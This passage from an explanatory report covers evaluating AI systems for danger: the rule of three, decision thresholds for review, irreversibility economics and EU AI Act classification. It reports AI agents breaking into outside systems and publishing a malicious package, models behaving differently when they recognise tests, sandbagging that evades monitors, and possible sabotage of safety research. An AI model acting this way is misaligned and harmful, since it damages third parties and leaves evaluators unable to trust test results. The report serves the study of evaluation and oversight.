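Some of those details suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but its estimate fits a small benefit better than none.

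It is also unclear how far the result applies elsewhere. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, help that a novice working alone would not have. On the other hand, participants may not have used the models as well as they could have, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. The researchers also added two new models that came out during the trial. Anthropic noted in its account of the ambiguous biology results that such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish. A reviewer assessing a late-2026 model therefore has a careful result about earlier models and still has to decide how much of it applies to the new one.

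### The rule of three

Evaluators often report that a model did nothing wrong in some number of trials. The rule of three turns that number into a limit on how often the model might fail. After n independent clean trials, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 1 per cent for 300 trials and 0.1 per cent for 3,000.

The derivation is short. If the model fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

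(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. For example, if the true failure rate is 1 per cent, a set of 300 trials would have no failures about one time in twenty.

Even a low limit can allow many failures in a product with many users. If people use a model a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean trials. The rule is therefore a useful check on claims that a few hundred tests have ruled out a rare disaster.

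The rule also needs the trials to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request may amount to little more than one trial, since a model that handles the first properly will probably handle the rest. Someone also has to notice the failures. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. It found three, and later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

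The most serious problem is that tests may not resemble real use. The 3/n limit applies only to the kinds of situations that the evaluators sampled from. OpenAI has argued that an evaluation should match real use in its mix of tasks and in how long the model works on them. Ten-minute trials, for example, are poor evidence about how an agent will behave when it works for a day.

Anthropic's incidents show how large the gap can be. They happened in cybersecurity exercises where the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Before release, Anthropic had rated the model's misaligned behaviour as low. The company later acknowledged that its tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation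 and reality and had no solution within the permitted targets.

When Anthropic built a test like that, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. At that rate, two independent trials would have had a 96 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Thousands of trials of other kinds could have found nothing wrong without making that behaviour any less likely in this test.

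Monitoring real use is one remedy, because the sample then comes from the situations that matter. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour of an earlier Mythos model appeared only during monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review. But some failures are too rare to show up in ordinary use, or too harmful to wait for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes using AI agents to search for them by changing a task repeatedly until the model misbehaves. This search can find failures that random trials would miss, but it doesn't measure how often they happen, so the rule of three doesn't apply.

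### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

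A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested during one, and if it does, it may not say so. Looking inside models can help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) reports that, in all six models studied, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. However, a distinction inside a model need not affect what the model does.

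Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little effect when reasoning models said they were being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect in a quick experiment on one programming task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, but it suggests that findings about one version may not hold for the next.

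Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The tests checked whether models respected warnings. Models that guessed this correctly succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, but those that thought they should resist malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a trick has a reason to ignore it. Telling models only that they were being evaluated did not significantly change their performance. Telling them what the test was for changed it a lot, and giving them a false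 purpose changed it in the opposite direction.

A model might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Researchers call this sandbagging, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that it could lead evaluators to underestimate how much harm a model can do. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that, when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. This shows that the model can sandbag when instructed to, but not that it has ever done so in an ordinary test. Anthropic has said that a model might sandbag because a person told it to or by its own choice, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

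Models that recognise a test can make a clean result much less informative even when most models are honest, because only the behaviour of dangerous models matters here. Suppose that half of all dangerous models recognise the stronger test and pass it by behaving well. A test that was supposed to catch 95 per cent of dangerous models now catches 47.5 per cent, and a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 10 per cent to 5.8 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. If every dangerous model recognised the test, a clean result would slightly raise the probability of danger, to 10.5 per cent, because a few safe models would still fail the test and no dangerous ones would.

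Hsu and Arnesen's finding bears on false alarms. If confusion about the purpose of a test raised its false alarm rate from 5 to 30 per cent, an alarm would imply a 26 per cent chance of danger instead of 68 per cent. A clean result would still be nearly as informative as before. So a reviewer who learns that a model recognised a test also needs to know whether this made its behaviour better or worse, and developers don't always report that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness shaping a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The company gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse.

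Running more of the same tests won't settle this. Evaluators can instead build scenarios from records of real work, or compare test results with the model's behaviour in use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. They can also intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Such interventions require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

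A clean result can have this weakness even without any sign of recognition. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. But the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that ran the study, cautioned in its summary that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which the study's method might not catch. The result is good evidence against careless sabotage but much weaker evidence against sabotage by a model that waits for a safe opportunity.

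### Unexplained warning signs

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems during a routine cybersecurity test. At that point, the transfers might have had a harmless explanation. The investigation found that AI agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

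A sign like this is evidence of danger, even before anyone explains it, if it is more common in dangerous systems than in safe ones. Suppose the probability of danger is initially 10 per cent, and the sign appears in 30 per cent of dangerous systems. If it also appears in 3 per cent of safe systems, the likelihood ratio is 10 and seeing the sign raises the probability of danger to about 53 per cent. If it appears in 20 per cent of safe systems, the probability rises only to about 14 per cent. Reviewers who have never recorded how often safe systems produce odd readings can't tell which case they are in.

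The reviewer should trace the sign to its cause. Rerunning the standard tests would be a poor substitute, particularly if the system passed them before the sign appeared. If the cause is a real failure that the tests missed, the reviewer also has reason to trust the tests less. Suppose that a test everyone thought caught 95 per cent of dangerous systems really catches 60 per cent. For every system the test cleared, the estimated probability of being dangerous should then rise from 0.6 to 4.5 per cent, even though nobody has observed anything new about those systems.

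Anthropic made a similar adjustment after its own incidents. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. That explanation blurs the distinction between an unknown and evidence of danger. The incidents were a reason to trust the earlier tests less, but they were also observations of models doing harm, which should itself raise the risk estimate.

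### When a missing test is suspicious

Some people would object that an untested system is more likely to be dangerous than the arithmetic implies. They would argue that a company with a safe product has every reason to test it and publish the result, so a company that hasn't done so probably has something to hide.

A developer's decision not to test is an observation about the developer, and it is evidence of danger if developers of dangerous systems skip the test more often than developers of safe ones. Suppose developers of dangerous systems skip it 40 per cent of the time, because their engineers suspect what it would show, and developers of safe systems skip it 20 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and a missing test raises the probability of danger from 10 to about 18 per cent. But if both groups skip the test 95 per cent of the time because it is new or very expensive,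 the probability stays at 10 per cent.

The objection is therefore strongest when the missing test is a cheap, standard one that competitors run routinely, and weak when it is an eight-week laboratory trial. A missing test can even be mild evidence of safety, for example if scientists tested the most suspicious chemicals first.

A developer that runs a test but refuses to publish the results gives more cause for suspicion than one that never runs it, since it knows what the test found and can no longer cite the cost of testing as an excuse. But there may be an ordinary explanation, such as legal advice not to publish, which careful companies can receive as well as reckless ones.

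A direct question can make silence more informative, but only if the developer could have answered it. After Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, the office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that the company had not fully answered several questions, including whether it could now affirm that those three incidents were the only ones. A company hiding a fourth would have avoided that question, but so would an honest company that didn't trust its own search, and Anthropic's first search had missed an incident. The company's failure to answer fully was therefore weak evidence of concealment, but a good reason to want a more thorough search.

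Disclosure raises the same difficulty. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* treats Anthropic's August 2026 report as a moderately good sign because the company volunteered a lot of alarming information, provided that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Readers can't check this from Anthropic's report alone.

Regulators may have another reason to be strict with a developer who hasn't tested. The developer is usually best placed to run the test, and may not bother if there is no penalty for skipping it. This incentive problem can justify requiring the test even if the estimated danger hasn't increased. Where suspicion is also justified, a good test can remove most of it. A clean result from the stronger test would lower the estimated danger of the suspicious developer's system from 18 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

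## Calculating when more review is worth its cost

An estimate that a system has a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous doesn't tell the reviewer whether to release it. That also depends on how much harm a dangerous system would do, how much good a safe one would do, and how well the available review can tell them apart. Six quantities are enough for a first calculation:

- p, the probability that the system is dangerous
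- L, the harm a dangerous system does after release
- B, the benefit of releasing a safe system
- q, the share of dangerous systems that review catches
- f, the share of safe systems that review wrongly stops
- C, the cost of the review, including the cost of delay

Putting a catastrophe in dollars is crude, but the answer depends only on the ratios between L, B and C, so a reviewer could use lives or any other unit instead.

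### The review condition and the three zones

If the company releases the system immediately, the average result is:

release now = (1 − p)B − pL

If it reviews first, some safe systems never reach customers and some dangerous ones slip through:

review first = (1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − q)L − C

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that review beats immediate release when:

pqL > (1 − p)fB + C

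The left side is the harm that review prevents on average. The right side is the benefit lost to false alarms plus the cost of the review. The company can also refuse the system outright, which is worth zero because nobody gets the benefit or suffers the harm.

Suppose L is $1 billion, B is $100 million, q is 0.5, f is 0.05 and C is $5 million. Review beats release when p is above 10/505, or about 2 per cent. Review beats refusal when p is below 90/595, or about 15 per cent. So release is best when p is below about 2 per cent, review when it is between 2 and 15 per cent, and refusal when it is higher.

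The earlier testing example gave three probabilities: 10 per cent for an untested system, 4.5 per cent after a clean result from a weak test, and 0.6 per cent after a clean result from a stronger one.

| Probability of danger | Release now | Review first | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | −$10.0 million | $30.5 million | 0 | Review |
| 4.5 per cent | $50.5 million | $63.2 million | 0 | Review |
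| 0.6 per cent | $93.4 million | $86.4 million | 0 | Release |

The middle row assumes that the review catches half of the dangerous systems that passed the weak test. Repeating that test might catch almost none of them.

Doctors use the same kind of calculation. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further tests above the upper one, and tests first in between. For a new system, releasing it is like withholding treatment, refusing to release it is like treating, and reviewing it further is like testing.

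The upper threshold of 15 per cent is low mainly because this review misses half of all dangerous systems. A review that caught 95 per cent of them for the same price would be the best choice from about 1 per cent to 62 per cent. A reviewer who calculates that refusal is the best choice should therefore check whether a better review exists.

The lower threshold depends heavily on L. If a dangerous system would do only $50 million of harm, review is better than immediate release only when the probability that the system is dangerous exceeds about 33 per cent. The same threshold applies to a company that would pay for only $50 million of a $1 billion disaster, perhaps because nobody could trace the rest of the harm to it. If that company also collects the whole benefit, its own interests favour immediate release at any probability up to 33 per cent, even if it is honest about the risk, while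 society gains from review above 2 per cent.

### Choosing a test

Nobody can look up q and f for a new system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case in which error-prone models scored about as well on a benchmark as more reliable ones, because some harms appeared only in use. The q of such a test is barely higher than its f, so passing it is very weak evidence that a model is reliable.

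Testing for a rare harm can also take a very large number of prompts, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release then makes sense only if the odds of danger are below 1 to 100, so a reviewer who starts from even odds needs a test result that cuts them a hundredfold. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of prompts, and an acceptable one to half as many, that takes 915 prompts with no harmful answers. If the dangerous model's rate is 0.01 per cent, and the acceptable one's is again half that, it takes 92,097.

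A more selective test can reach the same standard of evidence with far fewer runs. A procedure that draws harmful output from 90 per cent of dangerous models and only 10 per cent of safe ones would reach the hundredfold standard in three clean runs, if the runs are independent. Kaur points out that a procedure that draws harmful output from 90 per cent of both provides no evidence of whether a model is dangerous, despite its high success rate.

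Reviewers can also move the pass mark. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that doctors who treat a test's error rates as fixed will test too little. Many tests produce a score, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. The best pass mark for a review likewise depends on how likely the system is to be dangerous. At a 1.5 per cent probability of danger, the review in the example prevents $7.5 million of harm on average and costs $9.9 million, so it isn't worth doing. But if reviewers stopped only the systems with the worst scores, reducing q to 0.45 and f to 0.01, review would prevent $6.75 million of harm and cost about $6 million.

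### The value of information

The value of information is how much a reviewer can expect a decision to improve if they investigate a question first. The simplest case is a perfect test, which catches every dangerous system and never stops a safe one.

Suppose p is 5 per cent. Releasing now is worth 0.95 × $100 million − 0.05 × $1 billion, or $45 million on average. With a perfect test, the company releases the system only if it is safe, so the average rises to 0.95 × $100 million, or $95 million. It is therefore worth paying up to $50 million for the test, including the cost of any delay. At the same probability, the imperfect review in the example is worth about $20 million, four times its price.

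The perfect test is worth only $10 million when p is 1 per cent. Its value peaks at about $91 million when p is just over 9 per cent, where release and refusal are equally good. It falls to $50 million when p is 50 per cent, because the reviewer would refuse the system without the test, so the test changes the decision only if it shows the system is safe.

Information has no value if it can't change the decision. If the probability of danger is 0.6 per cent, an alarm from the imperfect review would raise it only to 5.7 per cent, where release is still better than refusal, so permanently stopping the system because of that alarm would be a mistake. The alarm would, however, justify a second, different review, because 5.7 per cent is inside the review zone.

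*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) used data from materials science and toxicology to estimate the most that extra evidence could cost and still be worth buying. The materials decisions concerned band gap, a property that affects how a material conducts electricity. Decisions based on benchmark results alone were wrong for 20.3 per cent of candidates. Buying another measurement for each doubtful candidate was worthwhile if it cost less than about 20.7 per cent of the cost of one wrong decision. In the toxicology data, 1.19 per cent of decisions were wrong and the limit was 1.18 per cent. Both limits were close to the error rate that the new evidence could remove, so a reviewer whose quick decisions are nearly always right has little reason to buy expensive tests.

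### Irreversible releases

The calculation so far assumes that release is final, but companies can sometimes withdraw a product. Suppose that p is 5 per cent, that waiting costs $5 million, and that reviewers will know in six weeks whether the system is dangerous, even if the company releases it now.

If release is irreversible, releasing now is worth $45 million and waiting is worth $95 million − $5 million, or $90 million. Suppose instead the company could withdraw a dangerous system in six weeks, after it had done only $40 million of harm. Releasing now would be worth 0.95 × $100 million − 0.05 × $40 million, or $93 million, and waiting would still be worth $90 million. The company should wait in the first case and release in the second, although the probability of danger is 5% in both.

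Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, established the general result in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness. A government that preserves the land can still develop it later, but it can't restore the wilderness after building on it, even if people turn out to value it highly. Preservation therefore has an extra value that calculations miss if they ignore future learning. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists even when the decision-maker isn't averse to risk.

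Waiting has this value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. A company that holds a model for six weeks while nobody investigates it doesn't get that value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, distinguishes waiting from paying for a pilot. Waiting keeps the firm's options open, but with a pilot the firm also learns how the technology would work in its own organisation. A limited release to vetted customers has a similar advantage over leaving the model switched off, as long as somebody monitors how they use it.

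### When expected learning supports caution

When people choose how much of something to use, the prospect of better science does not always favour more caution now, as *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) showed. In the paper's model, people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much of it has built up over time. Scientists will later learn more about how toxic it is.

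This prospect has two opposing effects. People who will be able to adjust to the news can expect to be better off later, so they worry less about the future and consume more today. But their later consumption will also vary more, depending on what the scientists find, and people who like to prepare for such swings will consume less today.

The balance depends on a function v, which measures how much satisfaction people get from each level of consumption. Risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike a gamble, and prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how strongly they save against future risks. Gollier and colleagues found that better information reduces consumption today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In a common family of functions, risk aversion at consumption x is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Published estimates of γ ranged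 from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may not hold.

In the simulation with γ at 0.5, the prospect of good information cut today's consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not reduce the accumulated stock faster than it decayed. With γ at 2 and no such restriction, the prospect of good information increased consumption.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so irreversibility can still favour waiting where the condition fails. They thought the exceptions were special cases. They also noted that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's simpler result covers all-or-nothing choices. That result therefore applies to a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can then copy). A company deciding how many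 customers to admit each month is closer to the harder problem, because its choice is a matter of degree.

### Adopting a technology that might cause a disaster

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied these ideas to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman found that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

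In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back to the old one, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. Adoption should be this slow partly because a year without a disaster is only weak evidence that none is coming. After 20 such years, the probability that one is coming has fallen only from 20 to about 8 per cent.

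If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement should slow adoption in this case because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because a short delay matters less to the long-run total when growth is faster. When damages are small compared with output, faster improvement favours faster adoption. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly in either case, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

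The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative. The 20 per cent is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changed that last assumption. If harms appear only in real use, slow adoption also slows learning. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, does damage of 100 in each if it is harmful, and has a 15 per cent chance of being harmful. Using it for one period loses 5 on average. But full use reveals whether it is harmful, and people can drop it if it is. The second period then has an 85 per cent chance of yielding 10, which is worth 7.65 if people discount the future by a tenth. The expected gain over both periods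 is 2.65, so they should adopt the technology even though the first period alone would bring an expected loss. Gans found that even if they could not drop it, partial adoption might still be worthwhile as a way to learn whether it is harmful.

Like Thierer's argument for learning from use, this one is much weaker for weapons than for chatbots.

Several papers from 2026 look for rules that work without settling this disagreement. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both through use and through the passage of time, and proposes a cap on how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Under this cap, society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly, whatever the firm privately knows and across a wide range of motives. This matters because, as *Robust Technology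 Regulation* (2024) points out, the people best placed to learn about a technology's harms often have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, arrive at something very close to a default of review. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. They argue that taxing the expected harm would work less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them expects.

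Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers how long to wait before launching an AI far more capable than people. He weighs the risk of launching it against the roughly 170,000 daily deaths that it might help prevent. Safety research reduces that risk over time. The longest waits make sense when the research is fairly slow, because a short wait is enough if it is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. When the initial risk is low, launching as soon as possible is best in Bostrom's model unless safety research is exceptionally fast. But the model counts only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who also cares about the future generations that a catastrophe would rule out has a much stronger reason to wait.

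### When nobody knows the probability

Suppose the testers can agree only that the probability of danger is between 1 and 20 per cent. With the original figures, the average results at the two ends of that range are as follows.

| | If p is 1 per cent | If p is 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $89 million | −$120 million |
| Review first | $84 million | −$29 million |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

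This range crosses both thresholds, so the reviewer needs a further rule. A narrower range of 3 to 12 per cent would not have required one, because all of it is inside the review zone.

One rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. That is refusal, which loses nothing, whereas review could lose $29 million and release $120 million. Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, the gap between the chosen option and whatever would have been best. Refusal could leave the company $89 million worse off than release, and release could leave it $120 million worse off than refusal. Review is never more than $29 million behind the best option, so a reviewer following this rule would choose it.

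A reviewer could also give each end of the range some weight. Review remains the best choice here until the pessimistic end gets about 74 per cent of the weight. Many people lean towards the pessimistic end when they don't know the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, list it as one of three effects that may support precaution, along with irreversibility and prudence. They also warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, for example to keep out foreign competitors.

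Critics object that a worst-case rule would make the company refuse every system for which anyone can imagine a disaster. Under such a rule, the reviewer ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes, and release could lose $1 billion while refusal loses nothing. The rule would also exclude any imperfect review, because the review could miss the problem and the company would then lose $1 billion plus the $5 million it spent on reviewing.

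This objection also applies in part to expected values. Someone who imagines a harm of $1 quadrillion and gives it a one-in-a-million chance gets an expected loss of $1 billion, which is ten times the benefit of the safe system.

The objection succeeds against any rule that lets people put whatever they like into the calculation. It is much weaker if the rule requires evidence for both ends of the range, such as results from comparable systems or a plausible account of how the harm would happen. Under Steel's consistency test, the same standard applies to refusal. If imagined harms counted, an imaginary pandemic that only this model could have stopped would rule out refusal.

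Even then, much depends on where the range ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that wants to limit both the monthly chance of an AI catastrophe and the delay to AI development. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so the paper requires both limits to hold at every level of productivity that the regulator can't rule out. In its scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17.2 months to make the final model safe enough, and development may take no more than 30 months. If research could be less than about 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can guarantee both limits.

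If the regulator can rule out such low productivity by a wide enough margin, a guarantee is possible. In one version, the lab starts with safety research and then catches up on development. At the lowest productivity that this plan can tolerate, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the lab's services over five years, including all the value from the first two. These figures rely on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way. But Gan shows why evidence about the worst plausible case can be worth more than a better central estimate.

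### When a lighter default is better

A lighter default, such as notice or a quick document check, makes sense when a fuller review would cost more than the harm it prevents. That can happen even if L is still $1 billion and B is $100 million.

| Change to the example | Release is best below | Refusal is best above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 per cent | 15.1 per cent |
| Review costs $20 million | 5.0 per cent | 12.6 per cent |
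| Review wrongly stops 30 per cent of safe systems | 6.6 per cent | 11.4 per cent |
| Review catches only 10 per cent of dangerous systems | 9.1 per cent | 9.1 per cent |

In the last row, review is never the best choice. A regulator with such a poor test should choose between release and refusal until someone develops a better test. The review zone would also disappear if the original review cost more than about $41 million, which could happen if hospitals or network defenders urgently needed the system.

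Small or reversible harms also favour a lighter default. So do harms that appear only in use, provided someone is monitoring the system and can withdraw it in time.

A default covers a whole class of systems, so the relevant p is the share of that class that is dangerous. If that share is 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent, then under the original figures reviewing every system would waste money, because the threshold is 2 per cent. A regulator could let these systems through with a notice and review only those that show a warning sign. If the sign is ten times as common in dangerous systems as in safe ones, finding it raises the probability that a system is dangerous from 0.5 to about 4.8 per cent, which is enough to justify the full review.

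## How AI laws presume which systems need stricter rules

Regulators can seldom estimate how likely a new system is to be dangerous, especially before it is finished. Lawmakers therefore tend to base stricter rules on something easier to observe. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, uses two such triggers. An AI system counts as high-risk if its intended use is on a list, which includes hiring and policing. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, counts as a "systemic risk" if training it took more than a certain amount of computation. Companies can rebut both presumptions, but the Act makes one much easier to rebut than the other.

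### Uses that count as high-risk

*Article 6* in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act presumes that AI systems need stricter rules when they have certain uses. Annex III lists these uses, in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, law enforcement and migration, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must manage the system's risks, document how it works, meet standards for training data and allow for human oversight. In most cases the provider also judges whether it has met these requirements. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an assessment by an outside body.

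A listed system escapes these duties if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to fit it into at least one of four exceptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgment
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

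A tool that puts job applicants' CVs into a common format would probably count as performing a narrow procedural task. If the tool also predicts which applicants will perform well, it is profiling them, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Having a manager make the final decision would not help much. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* says that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't by itself take a system off the list.

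The exceptions depend on a system's task, not its test results. The company selling the CV tool could make most of its case for an exception by describing the tool's purpose, without measuring how often someone misses an interview because the tool misread a foreign qualification.

### Checking the provider's assessment

The provider decides whether an exception applies and doesn't need anyone's approval. It must document its reasons before release, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to a national authority on request.

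Under *Article 80* in the Commission's edition, a national authority evaluates a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk if the authority has "sufficient reason" to think otherwise. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, the provider must make it comply within a set period. The provider faces fines if it fails to do so, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. *Article 6(1)*, an online guide to the classification rules, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time faces little under Article 80 beyond the expense of fixing a product already on sale.

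This presumption is weaker than it sounds, because the provider has to convince only itself before release, and the authority needs a reason to open a formal evaluation afterward.

In July 2026 the EU also reduced what the authority can see in the database by passing the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Providers of exempted systems no longer have to register a "short summary of the grounds" for the exemption (wording reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*) or the countries where the system is on sale. They still have to register which exception they rely on, according to the current text of the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. A French inspector can't tell from the database which exempted systems are on sale in France. The Omnibus justifies the cut as proportionate, and authorities can still request the full assessment of any exempted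 system, but the database now gives them less help in choosing which ones to ask about.

### The delay to December 2027

As of December 2026, no provider has to do any of this yet. The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It set a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, which a separate rule covers. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and going ahead would have made compliance much more expensive. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on classification, and released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May.

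When the preparations for review ran late, systems went on sale without review. The new dates are fixed, so the duties should begin in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) also criticizes the delay, but she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU gave itself more time instead of fixing this.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. One unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A private employer could buy a hiring tool in 2031 that first went on sale in November 2027 and whose maker never had to meet the high-risk requirements. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) The exemption gives companies a reason to release early and to avoid redesigning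 a product, even if the new design would be safer. EPA's case-by-case approach to chemicals had a similar bias towards those already in use.

### Models that count as a systemic risk

Under a rule already in force, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Recital 111*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51* in the Commission's edition, a model that has them poses a systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and attack, and report serious incidents.

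*Article 52* sets out the procedure.

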